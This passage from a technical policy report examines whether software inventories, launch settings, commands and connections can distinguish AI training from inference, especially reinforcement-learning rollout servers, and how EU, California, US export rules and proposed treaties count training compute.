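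### How much code they share now

Training and serving software have come closest together in how they are packaged. verl's *TorchTitan Backend* gives a single command that installs vLLM, FSDP and TorchTitan in one environment. But they are still separate projects with their own requirements. In another set of verl's instructions, users install vLLM first and then replace its version of PyTorch with the newer one that TorchTitan needs.

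Model code is less often shared. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) notes that most RL frameworks, including verl and OpenRLHF, define the model once for training and again for inference. TorchTitan's own RL software uses a single definition for its trainer and for vLLM. This also lets the two programs share compiled code, which cut start-up time by 36 seconds in a test with a small model.

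*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a partial version of the same idea. The developers connected their own trainer to NVIDIA's NeMo RL framework to avoid writing a second version of the model for reinforcement learning, which might have behaved differently from the first. They still used vLLM or SGLang with 8-bit numbers for rollouts.

Kernels that give identical results in both programs are the least common, and most published examples are tests on small or medium-sized models. Fireworks offers them commercially for GLM-5.2, but has validated the exact match only for training LoRA adapters.

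Even IsoExec, which shares both the model definition and the kernels, leaves much of the surrounding software separate. vLLM still schedules requests and manages the KV cache, and Megatron runs the training. Developers have mainly unified the forward pass, which training and inference have in common.

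## What a software inventory still shows

The name vLLM no longer shows that a job only does inference, but a software inventory can contain more than names. Depending on the inspector's access, it may cover:

- the packages installed on a machine
- the libraries that each process has loaded
- the settings with which the operator launched each program
- the commands that a program received while it ran
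- the connections between one job and others

The packages and libraries on a server usually cannot show whether it supports a training run or answers customers, but its settings, commands and connections often can, if the operator reports them honestly.

### Installed packages and loaded libraries

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, promotes software inventories, which it calls "software bills of materials", mainly to help organizations find components with known security flaws. CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents* distinguishes a "deployed" inventory, which lists the software present on a system, from a "runtime" inventory, which records what the system uses while it is running. Making a runtime inventory requires observing the system, and some details may appear only after it has run for a while.

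The software installed for a reinforcement learning job can differ greatly from the software it loads. NVIDIA's *Dependency Management* describes a single container for the NeMo RL framework that holds a separate Python environment for each kind of worker: one with Megatron's core library for the trainer, one with vLLM for generation, and a basic one for the workers that score answers. Every machine that uses the container therefore has both training and serving software installed, whatever its task. The loaded libraries are more informative, because a trainer runs in the Megatron environment, a generation worker runs in the vLLM one, and the script that directs the run uses neither.

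Lists of installed packages can also be wrong by accident. NeMo RL compares digital fingerprints of its dependency files with those recorded when the container was built, and warns the user if they differ. But this check does not detect a package that a researcher adds to an environment by hand.

Even a record of loaded libraries does not always separate the two jobs. TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, originally ran vLLM only as a separate process on different GPUs from the trainer, according to Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* (2025). vLLM now runs inside the trainer's process by default, as Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* describes. verl has moved in the opposite direction, away from a shared process.

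What an inventory shows also depends on the tool that records it. To avoid duplicates, Jakobsche and colleagues collect data only from the first of a program's parallel copies. This makes sense for a climate model, where every copy runs the same code. A reinforcement learning job may run a trainer on one machine and vLLM on another, so this method could miss either one, depending on how the user launched the job.

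Some tools give the whole job a single label. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018), a study of US research supercomputers, counted the processes under each program name, skipped a list of irrelevant programs and labeled the job with the most common remaining name. This method usually finds the main program in a scientific job. But the INTELLECT-3 training run used vLLM, an inference library, on 44 of its 60 machines, so a similar count of its libraries could label the whole run as inference.

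### Why PyTorch is a weak sign

vLLM uses PyTorch, which can also compute gradients and run optimizers. Finding PyTorch on a vLLM server therefore shows that some of the software needed for training is present, but this is true of ordinary vLLM servers as well. A rule that treated the ability to train as evidence of training would flag nearly all of them.

A software inventory can also make a job look like reinforcement learning when it does no training. An example program in vLLM's *New Weight Syncing* imports PyTorch, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM's weight-transfer code. It loads a model labelled as the training model and sends the weights to a vLLM server. A small reinforcement learning trainer could import the same libraries, but this program never computes a gradient. It only demonstrates the transfer. The server starts with dummy weights, so its answers change from nonsense to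 normal text once it receives the model's weights.

Partial matches cause further errors. Hugging Face's *Speeding Up Training* lists a component called `vllm-flash-attn3` among the options for TRL's trainers, including the one for supervised fine-tuning. The component speeds up attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. A search for "vllm" would therefore match a fine-tuning job that uses this component, even if the job has no inference engine and generates no text.

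### Launch settings that mark reinforcement learning

The clearest sign that a vLLM server is being used for RL training is the option `--weight-transfer-config`, which vLLM defines as "Configuration for weight transfer during RL training". Its value, such as `nccl` or `ipc`, also indicates whether the trainer has its own GPUs. The option does not identify the trainer, because it contains only the transfer method and the trainer sends the remaining details when it connects.

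The version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips has an even more explicit setting, `rl_config.enabled=true`. The vLLM project recommends it for all reinforcement learning deployments on these chips. It turns on the commands for pausing the server and updating its weights, and disables two memory features that interfere with updates or sleep mode.

Other settings are useful in reinforcement learning but also have ordinary uses:

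| Setting | Use in reinforcement learning | Possible use elsewhere | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--weight-transfer-config` | Receives weights from a trainer | Testing updates without a trainer | Strong |
| `rl_config.enabled=true` on Ascend | Applies the usual settings for RL | Testing an RL set-up | Strong |
| `--enable-return-routed-experts` | Lets the trainer repeat the engine's choice of experts | Studying how a model uses its experts | Fairly strong |
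| `--enable-sleep-mode` | Frees memory for a colocated trainer | Switching between served models | Weak |
| `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` | Enables pause and weight-update commands | Enabling sleep commands | Weak |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Reduces training–inference mismatch | Making answers reproducible | Weak |
| `--tokens-only` | Avoids converting tokens to text and back | Dividing a service among several machines | Weak |

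A service that only answers prompts can resemble a training job if it uses sleep mode. vLLM (2025) used sleep mode to serve two models in turn on one A100. Five switches, including the time spent answering prompts, took 113 seconds with level 1 sleep and 357 seconds when the engine restarted each time. The servers used both sleep mode and development mode, although no model was being trained.

The weight-transfer option is much better evidence, but it isn't proof. vLLM provides a tool that sends a stored model to a running server without a trainer, then compares answers and mathematics scores from before and after the update. One of the six transfer methods can also install published versions of a model from cloud storage, so a company could conceivably use it to update an ordinary service.

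The absence of the weight-transfer option is less informative than its presence, because some frameworks still use their own transfer code. TRL's documentation includes both approaches. Its guide to the vLLM integration starts the rollout server with `trl vllm-serve`, which contains the framework's name but needs no weight-transfer option. Hugging Face's guide to faster training uses `vllm serve` with the option, and TRL's name doesn't appear in the command. An inspector who searched only for the name or only for the option would miss one of these servers.

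SGLang shows fewer signs specific to training when it launches. According to SGLang, its weight-update commands require an administrator's key. The same key also enables commands that pause generation or release memory, so its presence does not show that a trainer is sending weights.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets the minimum contents of an inventory and makes configuration files optional. An inventory could therefore meet this standard without including any of the launch settings in the table. A rule that relied on those settings would have to require them explicitly.

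### Commands and connections

Launch settings show what an operator has prepared a server to do, while a log of commands can show what it then did. During reinforcement learning, the log would contain repeated weight updates, about every seven minutes for Qwen-CUA. A server that receives new weights once a month is more likely to be getting a routine upgrade.

An inspector can also query some servers directly. vLLM has a command that returns the version label of the current weights, though the operator can change the label without changing the weights. vLLM's optional control service reports whether the operator has configured weight transfer and sleep mode, but not how often anyone has used them. A log of completed updates is better evidence than the version label or the control service's report.

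SGLang's update commands differ in how much they show about the kind of job. The command to load weights from disk has an optional field for the trainer's step number. If that number rises from one update to the next, the server is probably working for a trainer. The command alone is weaker evidence, because SGLang also recommends it for adding servers that load an existing model.

The most useful information for a run on many machines is which jobs belong together. When vLLM uses NCCL, the request that opens the connection contains the trainer's network address and the number of participants. In vLLM's example program, that number would be nine for one trainer process and eight inference workers. An inspector could in principle have used such records from INTELLECT-3 to link the 44 vLLM servers to the 16 trainer machines, a link that no list of their libraries could show.

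Runtime inventories can include external connections, according to CISA's description. But a connection does not reveal what happens at the other end. The tool for testing updates connects to a server in much the same way as a trainer, and some trainers pass weights through shared storage without contacting the server directly. In that case, the link may be visible only in the file locations and the timing of updates.

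### Seven cases

The table below assumes that the inventory is truthful and that the job's settings, commands and connections can also be examined. Its entries are inferred from how the software works, not from a survey of real inventories, and individual jobs may differ.

| Case | Libraries | Other evidence | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | Inference engine and PyTorch | Customer requests; weights rarely change | Inference, but the use of the answers is unknown |
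| Colocated reinforcement learning | Inference engine and training library, sometimes in one process | Same-GPU weight transfer; often sleep mode | Very probably reinforcement learning |
| Rollout server | Inference engine and PyTorch | Weight-transfer setting; frequent updates; link to a trainer | Inference for a training run |
| Trainer node | Training library, often with an RL framework | Optimizer settings; links to rollout servers | Training; reinforcement learning if the links or framework show it |
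| Large evaluation | Inference engine and testing software | Fixed weights; a set of test questions | Inference, probably to measure a model |
| Synthetic-data generation | Inference engine and data-processing tools | Fixed weights; answers saved to storage | Inference, but later use in training is possible |
| Shared-chip fine-tuning | Inference engine with added training code | Adapter updates; unfamiliar modules or changed files | Training alongside inference, if the added code is active |

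A rollout server loads the same libraries as an ordinary serving job, so a software inventory alone can't distinguish them. Evaluations can be just as hard to tell apart from rollouts, since both may send thousands of mathematics problems to vLLM and check the answers with a short program. The best sign of rollouts is that the model's weights are updated repeatedly. Evaluations during a reinforcement learning run complicate this, because the same servers may alternate between testing the model and producing rollouts.

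Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in later training. Its producer may store the text for months before anyone trains on it, or never use it. The job that generates it then has no trainer to connect to while it runs, so even a complete record of the job cannot show what the text will be used for.

The trainer is easier to recognize, but its framework may not show which kind of training the job does. The presence of TRL is good evidence that a job is meant to train a model, but TRL supports both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The trainer class, such as `SFTTrainer` or `GRPOTrainer`, shows which method the user has chosen.

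A simple list works worst for shared-chip fine-tuning, because it might record a system like DeltaServe as vLLM and omit the code that trains adapters. CISA's new minimum standard could help because it requires a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, for each executable component whose file is available. The hash of an altered copy of the engine could then fail to match that of the released version.

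A mismatch would only be a reason to look more closely, since honest users also modify software. On LUMI, Jakobsche and colleagues found 175 distinct builds of the climate model ICON in 64 jobs by one user. They recognized related builds with fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files differ only slightly. But for Python programs, their tool hashes the main script and not the imported packages, so it would need an extension to recognize a modified copy of vLLM this way.

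### How much an inference engine changes the odds

A library can be evidence without being proof. Its value depends on how common it is in training jobs compared with other jobs. Bayes' rule turns these two frequencies into a probability:

P(training | engine) = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the share of jobs that are training jobs, *a* is the share of training jobs that load an inference engine, and *b* is the share of other jobs that load one.

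The following numbers are invented. Suppose a facility runs 1,000 jobs, of which 100 belong to training, including any separate rollout servers. Of the other 900, 765 (85%) load an inference engine. Before looking at the software, an inspector would give each job a 10% chance of belonging to training.

| Training jobs that load an engine | All jobs that load one | Probability of training with an engine | Probability of training without one |
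|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 767 | 2 / 767 = 0.3% | 98 / 233 = 42% |
| 70 of 100 | 835 | 70 / 835 = 8.4% | 30 / 165 = 18% |

If only 2% of training jobs load an engine, finding one in a job lowers the probability that the job is training from 10% to 0.3%. An inspector could then reasonably ignore most jobs that use vLLM. If 70% of training jobs load one, the probability falls only to 8.4%, and the same policy would miss 70 of the 100 training jobs. The absence of an engine is also a much weaker sign of training in that case.

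The share of a facility's jobs that are training also matters. If half were training, with the same 70% and 85%, finding an engine would lower the probability that a job is training only from 50% to 45%. An AI laboratory that does a lot of reinforcement learning could be closer to this case than a company that mainly serves models.

A specific launch setting can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 100 training jobs and 9 of the other 900 have the weight-transfer option. Finding it raises the probability of training from 10% to 82%, because 40 of the 49 jobs with it are training jobs. The probability falls only to about 6% if the option is absent, because 60 of the training jobs also lack it.

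Several marks together can strengthen the case, but related marks are not independent evidence. For example, vLLM accepts weight-transfer commands over HTTP only in development mode. Once an inspector knows that a server accepts these commands, finding that development mode is on adds no further evidence.

### The best case for inventories

A trainer has to run somewhere, so an honest and complete inventory of a facility that contains the whole run will list the trainer. An inspector who only needs to know whether any training takes place there can therefore leave the vLLM servers unclassified.

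Framework names also remain useful. An operator has little reason to run OpenRLHF or the NeMo RL training script for an ordinary chat service, and the name of the script or algorithm may confirm what the job is for. This evidence is strongest when the inspector sees the program running, because an installed framework could be left over from an earlier job.

But public names do not cover private software. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* discusses a study of supercomputer jobs in which 80–90% of the jobs that name matching had failed to categorize turned out to be users' own programs. That figure comes from scientific computing before the rise of large language models, so it does not apply directly to AI. An inspector at a company that has written its own trainer would still face the same problem and need the company to explain which program does what.

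Honest operators can solve much of this with labels. They could mark each process as a trainer, rollout server, evaluator or customer-facing service, and give every part of a training run the same run number. If a server switches from customer traffic to rollouts in the evening, a new timestamped label could record the change. These labels would supply information that a list of libraries lacks, especially when different machines or companies do different parts of the work.

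CISA's minimum elements for a software inventory already standardize some of the necessary record-keeping. They include the inventory's author, a digital signature, a timestamp and the stage of the software's life at which the inventory was created. If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. These fields do not identify a reinforcement learning run, but they make a declaration easier to check and correct.

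### When inventories are enough

If operators cooperate, a software inventory can still show what kind of job is running, but a list of libraries is usually not enough. The inventory should cover each process on every machine in the run, and include the relevant settings and the connections between jobs. A shared run number would help inspectors avoid mistaking a training run's rollout servers for a separate inference service. Inspectors would still need to allow for accidental omissions, new versions and software they do not recognize.

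An operator who wants to hide training controls the software's names and settings, so an inventory that lists only inference software cannot establish that no training is taking place. A digital signature shows who signed the inventory and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the inventory was accurate when it was signed.

If a rule restricts training, an operator has little reason to declare training that did not happen, so an admission is usually credible. A denial needs supporting evidence that the operator cannot easily change, such as suitable physical measurements. A signed declaration is still useful because it commits the operator to a specific account that inspectors can compare with that evidence.

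## What rules count as training, and what declared software would tell them

An accurate software inventory can show which machines change a model's weights and which only generate text. Whether that settles a job's legal category depends on how the rule defines training, and current laws and proposals define it differently.

### Operation, purpose and result

A rule can define training by operation, purpose or result. A definition based on operation covers machines that compute gradients or update weights. One based on purpose covers machines whose output feeds an update, even when another machine makes the update. One based on result covers any computing that produces a more capable model.

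| Job | Does it update weights? | Does its output feed an update? | Does a more capable model come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer in a successful reinforcement learning run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rollout server in the same run | No | Yes | Yes, together with the trainer |
| Trainer in a failed experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic-data generation | No | Only if someone trains on the data | Only if that training works |
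| Evaluation of a finished model | No | No | No |

A software inventory suits the first definition best, because a machine needs some kind of training software to update weights. Applying the second requires knowing where the output goes, and it may go to another company or sit in storage for months. Applying the third requires testing the finished model.

### How the EU counts training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

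An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which operations to count. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers let the Commission evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million.

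The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a survey of the amendments by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change to how providers count compute. The survey dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since they are dated 18 July 2025.

The annex defines training compute in two ways. To find out whether a model has systemic risk, providers should generally count all the computation that contributed to its capabilities. For other models, they count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The first definition is based roughly on the computation's purpose, and the second on the operation it performs.

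A model can therefore have two totals, one to compare with 10^25 and another to compare with 10^23, the level above which the European Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. However, the Commission's FAQ uses the word "cumulative" for both thresholds, so the distinction may be less firm than it looks in the annex.

The broader count includes some inference. If a company trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it should count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples it discarded. In the annex's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

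The broader count also lets providers leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions (the critics in PPO). They need not count the training of a parent model whose outputs a new model learns from, or research that improved the model only through what its developers learned. Recomputed activations do not count either, so a provider whose trainer does 8*N* operations per token to save memory still reports 6*N*.

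The threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model that matches them even if it falls below the threshold. In disputed cases, a model's capability can therefore matter more than the amount of computation.

### Rollouts under the EU guidelines

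The annex never mentions rollouts, so their treatment has to follow from the general rule and the examples:

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes and optimizer steps on the main model | Yes | Explicit |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Explicit |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No | Explicit |
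| Evaluations that only measure the model | No | Explicit |
| Training a reward model or critic | No | Explicit |
| Generating rollouts, including discarded ones | Very probably | Inferred from the rule on synthetic data |
| Running a reward model to score rollouts | Probably | Inferred from the general rule |
| Answering customers whose reactions later train the model | Unclear | The annex does not address it |

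The case for counting rollouts is strong. A model generates them, the public normally cannot see them, and the model then trains on them, so they fit the description of private synthetic data. They also contribute to the model's capabilities, which is the general test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, notes that some newer training methods rely heavily on "inference-style computation". Its example is self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself.

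Under the narrower definition, it is less clear whether rollouts count. A rollout affects an update, but a provider could argue that only the trainer's passes over the rollout contribute directly. This matters to companies that modify someone else's model, because they normally take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Counting rollouts could put a reinforcement learning run over that threshold.

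Suppose pretraining took 4 × 10^24 operations and the trainer in a later reinforcement learning run took another 4 × 10^24. If the run used every rollout once, generating them would add a third as many operations as the trainer took, or 1.3 × 10^24. If it discarded 60% of its rollouts, as the first SemiAnalysis run did, and used the rest once, generation would add 3.3 × 10^24, assuming the discarded rollouts were as long as the others.

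| Operations included | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and the trainer | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the rollouts that the trainer used | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the discarded rollouts | 11.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

The discarded rollouts push this model over the threshold. A provider would struggle to predict this, because the Commission expects a first estimate before a large pretraining run begins, when nobody knows how many rollouts the later run will discard. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reported 8.0 × 10^24 would be off by 17% if the later run used all its rollouts and by 42% if it discarded 60% of them.

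The annex describes two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the model's architecture and includes the formula

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. This covers the trainer's work but not generation, so a provider that uses it for reinforcement learning would have to add about 2*P* operations for every token the model generated.

The other method starts from the hardware:

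*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed the chips reached. The provider has to include the rollout servers in *N* and use a realistic *U* for them. One of the annex's examples uses a *U* of 50%. Piché and colleagues assume about a tenth for generation, so using 50% for rollout servers would overstate the servers' operations about fivefold.

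A software inventory could help to establish *N*, but only if it links each rollout server to its run.

Training on customers' conversations is harder to classify. The Commission regards later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the updates probably count as training. It is less clear whether the service's answers to its customers count as synthetic data. The model generated them and the trainer used them, but customers would have received the same answers even if no training had followed.

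### The industry objection

Some companies did not want the compute spent generating synthetic data to be counted at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, was written before the Commission finished the guidelines. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data that ends up in a training run. It also says that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute that went into the part they use.

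The Commission's rule avoids the second problem, because a developer that counts every sample does not have to separate the used ones from the rest. But the developer still has to decide which samples belong to which model. That could be difficult if a company builds a dataset over several months, edits it repeatedly and uses it for several models. The annex adds another difficulty by exempting failed experiments in data generation, so discarded samples count if they were part of a successful effort but not if the whole effort failed.

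The objection is much weaker for rollouts. An RL framework requests each rollout for a particular run and passes it to a particular trainer, so it can easily record how long the rollout was and whether the trainer used it.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warned that questions about which activities to count would stay unresolved without a standard method. The EU guidelines have since answered several of them, but other governments may answer them differently.

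### California and the US export rules

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face further requirements.

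The law therefore names reinforcement learning but not rollouts or synthetic data. The computing for reinforcement learning would naturally include rollouts, since the method cannot work without them. A developer could more easily justify leaving out synthetic data that it generated long before the run.

US export rules for AI chips depend much less on the type of workload. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased exports to China of chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, now reviews export applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The conditions concern the chip's speed and memory bandwidth, its destination and its users. Independent laboratories test the chips' specifications, not the software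 that runs on them. The rule mentions training and inference together, as services that the recipient has to control.

One condition does depend on training. Companies that rent out the chips must not transfer model weights "trained on" them to users that the licence application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees. The rule does not define "trained on". If the exported chips only generated rollouts and a trainer elsewhere updated the weights, the chips were used for training but did not perform the updates, and a company could honestly decide either way whether the weights were trained on them.

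The Bureau of Industry and Security added a rule on remote access in November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. On this description, the requirement depends on who receives the computing power and how much, not on whether they use it to train a model or run a chatbot.

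None of these rules relies on declared software. The EU and California count operations and leave the counting to developers, who know what each job was for. The export rules hardly need to classify jobs. The Commission can demand information from a provider and could presumably ask for software records, but it could use them only to check the provider's estimate. A list of libraries is more attractive when an outsider has to classify jobs without knowing their purpose, as would happen under several proposals.

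### Cloud companies and a draft treaty

If cloud companies classified jobs for regulators, as *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes, the results would be most reliable when one company hosted the whole run. Suppose a customer rented chips for the trainer from a cloud company and used Fireworks' servers for rollouts. The cloud company would correctly report training, and Fireworks would correctly report inference. Under any rule that counts rollouts, a regulator who added up only the reported training would get a total that was too low.

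The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues needs an even clearer boundary between training and the use of existing models. A run whose trainer does 6 × 10^21 operations stays below the treaty's supervision threshold of 10^22 if only the trainer's operations count. With as many discarded rollouts as in the EU example, generation would add 5 × 10^21 operations and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^22.

Inspectors who classified each machine by its own software would count the rollout servers as permitted. That classification would be hard to defend, because a server that receives new weights every few minutes does not run an existing model for long.

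### Waiting periods and pauses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Governments could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would depend on how strong the trained model is and would restrict what developers use it for.

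Much of what the waiting period restricted would be inference, such as writing code for experiments. A model can write code for a customer's website and for the developer's next trainer on the same server, with the same engine and settings, so declared software could not show which it was doing. A rule that permitted all inference would therefore allow work that the waiting period was meant to restrict.

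A company that pauses only some of its own work also has to decide which jobs to stop. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning.

Stopping the trainers would halt weight updates, but it would not settle whether rollout servers may finish their answers or whether researchers may use those servers to evaluate the latest weights. Rollouts would not become stale during the pause, because staleness is measured in updates, not days. Under a pause by operation, the servers could keep preparing rollouts for the trainer until they reached the run's staleness limit, which a pause by purpose would forbid.

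Managers within a company can settle such questions by listing the jobs, since their staff know what each one is for. If several companies promised each other a pause, they would need a written definition that all of them applied in the same way.

### Errors of a rule based on declared software

Suppose a rule did rely on declared software. It would classify a job as training if the job loaded a training library, and as inference if it loaded only an inference engine. The EU's broader count offers a useful comparison, because it deals with so many kinds of computation. Every declaration in the following table is true:

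| Job | Category by software | EU count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rollout server | Inference | Very probably included | Missed |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Inference | Included | Missed |
| Generating synthetic data for public release | Inference | Left out | None |
| Evaluation on a separate vLLM server | Inference | Left out | None |
| Evaluation inside a colocated reinforcement learning job | Training | Left out | False alarm |
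| Training a reward model | Training | Left out | False alarm |
| Failed experiment that only taught the researchers something | Training | Left out | False alarm |

Rollout servers are the most serious omission for reinforcement learning. They can make up three quarters or more of a run's chips, though usually a smaller share of its operations. The rule would classify each server correctly by operation but still understate the size of the run.

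Whether generating synthetic data counts as training may depend on what happens after the job runs. A company can generate a dataset in March, decide in June to train on it and publish it in September. The forward passes that produced the data would not count in March, would count in June and might no longer count after publication. These later events don't change the software the job used, so a declaration made in March would need later corrections about how the data was used.

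The rule classifies evaluations correctly only if they run separately from training jobs. Moving a test from a colocated reinforcement learning job to a vLLM server would reclassify it from training to inference, even though the questions and the model's weights stayed the same. Honest companies could therefore report different amounts of training only because they organize their machines differently.

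A regulator could catch more rollout servers by treating every job with an inference engine as training, but in the invented facility with 1,000 jobs, this would wrongly flag 765 jobs to catch 70. Also looking for the weight-transfer option would reduce the false alarms to 9, but would miss 60 of the 100 training jobs. It would not help with synthetic data, because a server that generates it does not need weight transfers.

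The consequences of an error depend on the rule. Under the AI Act, a provider that failed to count its rollouts might wrongly conclude that its model was below the threshold and skip the safety duties. After a false alarm, it would file an unnecessary notification and perhaps have to argue with the Commission. Under the draft treaty, an undetected server could contribute to a forbidden training run, while a false alarm could interrupt a lawful service that many people use.

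The two kinds of error would not reliably cancel out. A company that did a lot of reinforcement learning on separate servers would report too little training, while one that trained many reward models and abandoned many experiments would report too much. A regulator who compared the two by their declared software could easily conclude that the wrong one was closer to the limit.

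## Other grounds for classifying a workload

Regulators could classify workloads by evidence other than declared software, or use that evidence to check a declaration. A separate rollout server is a good test of any alternative, because it loads the same libraries as an ordinary chat service but produces data for training. The table gives short answers for six approaches, assuming that the operator cooperates.

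| Approach | Does it link a rollout server to training? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a whole run at once | Yes, if the operator lists every server | The list depends on the operator |
| Recording where weights come from | Yes, if the records also cover outputs | Secure versions need better chips |
| Measuring the chips | No, it correctly detects inference | Purpose leaves no physical trace |
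| Limiting bandwidth | No, but a strict limit slows weight updates | Small runs fit inside the limit |
| Accounting for all chip time | Yes, if inspectors trace the trainer's data | Re-running work needs a trusted facility |
| Regulating inference too | No, but some rules would no longer need it | Ordinary services face new duties |

### Declaring the whole run

The simplest change is to have operators declare runs instead of jobs, using shared run numbers. For INTELLECT-3, the operator would file one entry covering the 16 trainer machines, the 44 inference servers and the orchestrator, stating what each did and when. A regulator could then count only the 16 machines that updated the weights, or all 60 that contributed to the updates.

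Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Organizations would confidentially declare their large-scale computing, including model weights, training code, and the data used in training and deployment. "Large-scale" means roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do in several months. Inspectors would check that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that no large-scale work is missing. They adapted the scheme from the one the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material.

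A server listed under the wrong workload could pass such checks. Suppose an operator truthfully declares which model and prompts a server ran, but mistakenly lists the server under customer service instead of the training run it served. The operator has described the computation accurately and accounted for all chip time, but the total for the training run is too low. The declaration therefore needs to list the servers in each run. Honest operators can produce this list easily, because the orchestrator needs a record of where to send its prompts.

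The list must also show when each server worked on the run. If a server answers customers for 18 hours a day and generates rollouts for six, counting the whole day toward the run would overstate its contribution fourfold. Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates their billing and hardware data as ready to use, but notes that each company's data cover only its own machines.

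Staff can help check the list, since engineers know what their servers are for. Baker and colleagues say interviews and whistleblower programmes are the methods governments could introduce soonest. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names 529 contributors, so a developer giving a false account of a large project would need many people to keep quiet. This safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

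Full declarations would include a company's most valuable secrets, but Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors do not need to see them. An agreed program could check the declaration on hardware that both sides trust and report only whether it passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations. Companies could start by declaring only a list of machines, times and run numbers, which would reveal much less than weights and code.

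### Recording where weights come from

Another possibility is to record every change to a model's weights. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign certificates of their own work. One certificate could show which code and data produced a model, and another could show which model produced a piece of text. For reinforcement learning, the records could work like this:

1. After an update, the trainer records a digital fingerprint of the new weights, together with the fingerprints of the previous weights and of the rollouts it used.
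2. Each rollout server records when it loaded the new weights.
3. The server attaches its own identity and the weights' fingerprint to every rollout.

An inspector could start from the finished model and trace its updates back to every server that contributed to them. This would also work for synthetic data that had been stored for months.

The records have to cover outputs as well as weight changes, because weight changes alone would not be enough to classify a workload. Servers that test new versions of a model during a run also receive frequent weight updates, as do Cursor's customer-facing servers, while a server generating synthetic data receives none.

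Fingerprints keep the weights secret, but a full history still reveals how a company trains its models. Records of outputs could also expose customers if the company later trains on their conversations.

Cooperative operators could begin with ordinary software, since vLLM can already label tokens with the version of the weights that produced them. Making the records hard to forge is much more difficult. Baker and colleagues say that developers have released a limited version of such certificates, but that current chips' security features are probably not robust enough. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. If existing chips could not be secured, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that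 it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

Supporters answer that no other method shows so directly what a chip computed. Baker and colleagues also suggest starting with methods that are ready sooner and adding secure chips later.

### Measuring the chips

Training and inference use a chip differently, so an inspector might be able to tell them apart without seeing any software. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

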